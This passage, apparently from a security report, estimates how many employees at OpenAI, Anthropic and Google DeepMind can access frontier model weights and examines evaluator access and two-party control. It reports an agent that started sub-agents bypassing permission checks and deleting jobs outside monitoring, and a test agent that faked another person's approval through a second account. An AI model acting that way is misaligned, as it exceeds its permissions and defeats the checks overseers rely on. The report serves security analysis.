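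Some evaluators work with several developers, which could make them unusually attractive to spies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An employee of one developer would rarely have such access at the other three. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address the risk that assessors might use what they learn for a competitor rather than the risk of spying.

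Governments have also received access. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unpublished prototypes of its safeguards and test models with the guardrails removed, CyberScoop reported, and Anthropic let British and American government researchers test Claude at several stages of development. The researchers could have run these tests without holding a copy of the weights. The British institute assessed 30 models in two years, so its staff must have used many systems before or soon after their release.

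Embedded evaluators might be able to find out how many employees can reach the weights, but the companies could stop them from publishing the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. That assessment was about the speed of research, and Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. This would be a weak reason to redact a headcount, which would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

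At OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that 300 colleagues could open the weights, Apollo would need confirmation or other evidence to publish that number. If OpenAI declined to confirm something, Apollo could still report that it had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

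### Agents that work with an employee's permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file search or a program that runs commands. It needs an account to work inside a company. If it uses an engineer's account, or one with the same permissions, it can do much of what the engineer can, including things the engineer never intended it to do.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that an employee had given an agent a loosely defined task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover these agents. Its staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, according to ai.rud.is.

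Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

The harm resembles what ByteDance accused its intern of doing, since both involved interfering with other jobs on shared machines. The intern would have had to interfere deliberately, though, while Anthropic's employee apparently just delegated work. An honest, careful person with wide permissions used to pose little risk of sabotage, but can now cause the same damage by accident if an agent misunderstands a request.

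Agents also let one person find more, so people worry more about OpenAI's shared code repository than they used to. Anthropic asked Claude to review a draft of its August risk report and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. In 24 minutes, where a human reviewer would probably have needed days, Claude compared the draft with the company's records, criticised three omissions or weaknesses, and reported that senior staff had disagreed about the risk level.

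That review was authorised and useful, but a dishonest employee could ask an agent to look for something else. Wide permissions that few people fully used have therefore become more dangerous, even if the same number of people hold them.

Agents can also act more often than people. At Northmere, the invented company, 220 people can start a training job from the new model. If each of them runs ten agents with full permissions, 2,200 agents can start one too, and the 220 people no longer make every decision themselves. Northmere could give each agent only the permissions its task requires, so that an agent asked to tidy up some training data couldn't start or delete a job.

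Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents in isolated environments or has a separate system check their actions, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Its monitors also send about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers for closer review. That may be enough to find common problems, but a single harmful session among a very large number could easily go unnoticed.

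Two-party control also needs adjusting, because it assumes that the second party is a different person. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used a second account to fake another person's approval. This should be harder on a developer's internal system, where each account belongs to a known employee. But if one engineer's agent requests access to the weights and a colleague's agent approves it, the records will show two names even though neither person has read the request. A company can prevent this by requiring both engineers to confirm with a physical security key, as long as they read what they are approving.

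## How many people is it, and has the number grown or shrunk?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, between a few dozen and about a thousand employees per company can probably open a frontier model's weights, now or after asking for access. A reasonable central guess is about 200 per company. No developer has published the number, so this estimate combines partly public headcounts with assumptions about how many staff have access.

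All three companies have hired heavily since 2020, and at least two have also tightened their rules on access. Outsiders can't tell which of these changes had the larger effect on the number of employees with access.

### How many people work there

Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable because it comes from the company's IPO registration filing. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

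OpenAI had between 100 and 200 employees in 2020 and roughly 770 in November 2023. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times article based on two unnamed people, reported that the company had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 that year. The planned hiring included sales and product development as well as engineering and research.

Google DeepMind's staff are harder to count because the lab is part of a much larger company. *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, estimates 4,013 people in March 2026. That is 109.3 per cent more than in 2023, which implies about 1,900 people then. The blog of MokaHR, which sells recruitment software, puts the 2026 figure at around 8,000. The two figures may differ because they include different Google staff, since Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain,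 in 2023.

| Company | 2020 | 2023 or 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 to 200 | About 770 (November 2023) | About 4,500 (March), with a plan for 8,000 |
| Anthropic | Did not exist until 2021 | About 940 (end of 2024) | About 5,300 (September) |
| Google DeepMind | About 1,000, before the merger | About 1,900 (2023, implied) | About 4,000 or 8,000 |

The share of staff in technical jobs is even less certain. Revelio Labs puts 42.1 per cent of DeepMind's workforce in engineering, 35.8 per cent in finance and operations, and 22.1 per cent in sales and marketing. These categories cover the whole workforce but include none for researchers, so some researchers may be in the wrong group. The true technical share at a research lab is probably higher than 42 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to many customers and need more sales staff, which would lower their technical share.

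### An estimate for each kind of access

The number of people with a given kind of access is

headcount × technical share × share of technical staff with that access.

The estimate below assumes a technical share of 40 per cent at the low end and 60 per cent at the high end. The last factor is different for each kind of access, and no company has published it, so those percentages are assumptions too. For copying weights at Anthropic, the low and high results are

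5,300 × 0.40 × 0.02 ≈ 42 and 5,300 × 0.60 × 0.25 ≈ 800.

| Kind of access | Assumed share of technical staff | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the weights, now or on request | 2% to 25% | 36 to 1,200 | 42 to 800 | 32 to 1,200 |
| Starting a training job from the model | 10% to 50% | 180 to 2,400 | 210 to 1,600 | 160 to 2,400 |
| Making a deployment change, alone or with approval | 3% to 20% | 54 to 960 | 64 to 640 | 48 to 960 |

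The OpenAI figures use headcounts of 4,500 and 8,000, and the Google DeepMind figures use 4,000 and 8,000. The figures exclude staff elsewhere in Google who run its data centres or put its models into products, so the last column may be too low.

Under the low assumption of 2 per cent, about ten people at Anthropic could open the weights in each of four groups likely to need them: those who train models, run them for customers, study how they work inside, and protect them. That is possible if nearly everyone else works through restricted interfaces. Under the high assumption, one technical employee in four could open the weights. A company might reach that level if it let whole development teams request access and seldom revoked it.

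The central guess of 200 is roughly the geometric mean of the low and high results (the square root of their product), so it depends on the assumptions as much as those results do.

Where companies limit outgoing data, fewer people could probably take a complete copy out of the company.

More people can probably start training jobs, because most teams that improve a model have to test their ideas on it. Fortune (2026) notes that few people know from experience how to train or improve a frontier model. But many people without that experience can have permission to start a job, and an inexperienced engineer can still damage a model.

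The estimate for deployment changes covers everyone who can propose and carry out a change with a colleague's approval. Probably far fewer can make one alone. A service that runs day and night needs someone who can act alone in an emergency. If a company divides its service into five parts and eight engineers take turns being on call for each, 40 people would have that power, or fewer if some can only restore an earlier version.

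Better headcounts would not narrow these ranges much. For OpenAI, the highest estimate of how many people can open the weights is about 33 times the lowest. With exact figures for its headcount and the share of its staff who are technical, the highest would still be 12.5 times the lowest, entirely because the estimates assume different shares with access.

### How the estimate compares with published figures

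The central guess of 200 is four times the 50 people RAND would allow to work on weights directly. Some of RAND's experts wanted companies to cut the number to "the low tens", so they must have thought it was higher in 2024. Google DeepMind has admitted that "many people" have access, which also fits hundreds better than dozens, though the phrase is vague. Oliver Habryka and the people he consulted imagined 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders at Anthropic in 2025, which is within the range given here, but they were guessing from outside.

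Saunders, the only person to give a number after working inside a leading developer, says "hundreds of other engineers" could have stolen GPT-4. If "hundreds" means at least 200, they made up at least 26 per cent of OpenAI's 770 employees in November 2023. If 60 per cent of employees were technical, they made up at least 43 per cent of technical staff, well above the highest share assumed here. The same number would have been a larger share in 2022, when the company was smaller.

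This suggests that effective access can be several times wider than the authorised access the estimate covers. If the same 43 per cent of technical staff could get around the controls at a company with 4,500 employees, about 1,200 people could take the weights. OpenAI has changed its systems since Saunders left, so this figure illustrates what a similar flaw would mean today and is not an estimate of how many OpenAI employees could now take the weights.

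In 2024, some companies may not have been able to count these people reliably themselves. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the obvious first step was to put every copy of the weights in one managed system that would control who may open them, record every use and prevent simple copying. He thought AI companies were working towards this but had not yet done it comprehensively. Until they did, a permission list would miss anyone who could open a copy outside that system.

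### Why a smaller share can mean more people

Suppose a company has 800 staff and 40 per cent of them, or 320 people, can open the weights. A few years later it has 8,000 staff, and 8 per cent of them, or 640 people, can open the weights. The share has fallen by four-fifths, but twice as many people could now steal the model. To get back to 320 people, the company would have to cut the share to 4 per cent.

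The number of people with access falls only if the share of staff with access shrinks faster than the workforce grows. Anthropic's headcount grew about 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the number fell only if the share fell by more than 82 per cent. For example, if 15 per cent of its employees, or 141 people, had access in 2024, the share would have had to fall below 2.7 per cent. The share would have had to fall by more than 83 per cent at OpenAI between November 2023 and March 2026 and, based on Revelio Labs' growth figure, by more than 52 per cent at Google DeepMind since 2023.

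These thresholds are less demanding than they look. If a company with 1,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, the share of employees with access to the weights halves even though nobody has lost access. Revelio Labs reports that sales and marketing was DeepMind's fastest-growing group, up 18 per cent. A falling share is therefore poor evidence of tighter security, and a company that wants to show progress should publish the number of people with access as well.

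Staff turnover also affects how many people have ever had access. Fortune, citing data from Zeki, reported that DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for every one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. To grow by 100 people, it would hire about 109 and lose nine at the earlier ratio, but hire about 200 and lose about 100 at the later one. The higher turnover leaves the company with many more permissions to cancel and more former employees who remember how its models work.

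### What a second approval does to the number

Two-party control makes "how many people can open the weights?" harder to answer with one number. Suppose that 200 employees may request access and that each of them may also approve a colleague's request. Nobody can open the weights alone, so the company could truthfully give the answer as zero. But any two of the 200 can do it together, and the number of possible pairs is

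200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900.

The answer of zero is also correct only if the rule has no exceptions. If five people can bypass it, those five can act alone and 200 can act in pairs.

The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of people. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs and a group of 50 has 1,225, so halving the group removes about three-quarters of them. A company therefore has a reason to keep reducing the number of people with access even after it starts requiring a second person's approval.

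Having 19,900 possible pairs doesn't make the system more dangerous than one in which 200 people can act alone. If each person is 99.9 per cent reliable and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of the 200 is unreliable is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The chance that at least two are unreliable is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.018.

Requiring a second approval therefore cuts the risk from about 18 per cent to just under 2 per cent, although the same 200 people can still request the weights. The benefit is smaller if some approvers are careless, because a dishonest engineer can look for a careless one among 199 colleagues.

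Separating the two roles helps more. Suppose that the 200 can only make requests, and ten other people approve them. The number of possible pairs falls to 2,000, and the chance of an unreliable person in both groups is

(1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) ≈ 0.002.

That is about a tenth of the risk when everyone can approve requests. But if each of the 200 makes one request a week, each approver has to judge 20, and may start to accept plausible reasons without checking them. The approvers also become obvious targets for bribery or threats because there are only ten of them.

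### Tightening and loosening since 2020

Most of the known changes since 2024 have made it harder for an employee to access model weights unnoticed, but fewer have clearly reduced the number of employees allowed to request access.

| Date | Change | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an interface and keeps the weights private | Tighter for outsiders |
| 2022 | Two part-time staff run Anthropic's security for a time | Weak supervision |
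| 2022 to early 2024 | Flaws at OpenAI let hundreds of engineers reach its best models, by Saunders's account | Wider in practice |
| 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind | Probably wider |
| June 2024 | OpenAI describes multi-party approval and expiring permissions | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Anthropic describes two-party control, but excludes staff who can request access from the attackers its standard must stop | Tighter control, looser standard |
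| Mid-2025 | OpenAI reportedly puts more projects in closed "tents" | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its detailed list of required controls | Looser commitment |
| April to August 2026 | Anthropic reduces the number of accounts with standing access | Tighter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI says it has reduced standing privileges in its research systems | Tighter |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce evaluators who will work inside the companies | Slightly wider for outsiders |

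The merger at Google probably increased the number of people working on a single model. According to MokaHR, the company assigned hundreds of engineers from both labs to build Gemini. Many of them may already have had access to other models, so the total number of people with model access across Google could have stayed the same while the number who could reach its best model rose.

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of information security, said nine months after joining that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", the model weights. He told VentureBeat that the weights received more of the company's security resources than anything else (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). This is good evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously well before it published its rules on two-party control, but he could have been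 thinking about hackers, employees or both.

### Has the number fallen at each company?

A change is documented here if a filing or independent evidence supports it, and claimed if it rests on the company's own word.

| Company | Total staff | Standing access | People who may open the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up, according to press reports | Down, claimed | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Up, documented | Down, claimed | Unknown |
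| Google DeepMind | Up, according to outside estimates | Unknown | Unknown, with a stated goal of reducing unilateral access |

Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times and Reuters gave some support to OpenAI's claim. They described tighter access to projects, code and documents, but did not say how many people could access model weights.

Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access, but the people who held those accounts may have kept the right to request access. So the number of people with access at any given moment may have fallen while the number who could get it grew with the company.

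For Google DeepMind, even the direction of standing access is unknown, because Google has not said whether it has made progress towards its goal.

Since 2020, the number of people with access is more likely to have grown than shrunk at OpenAI, and it has certainly grown at Anthropic, which did not exist in 2020. OpenAI had fewer than 200 employees that year, so even if all of them could open GPT-3's weights, the number was no higher than the central guess for today. The direction since 2023 is much less clear, because both companies grew fastest and introduced most of their known controls in that period.
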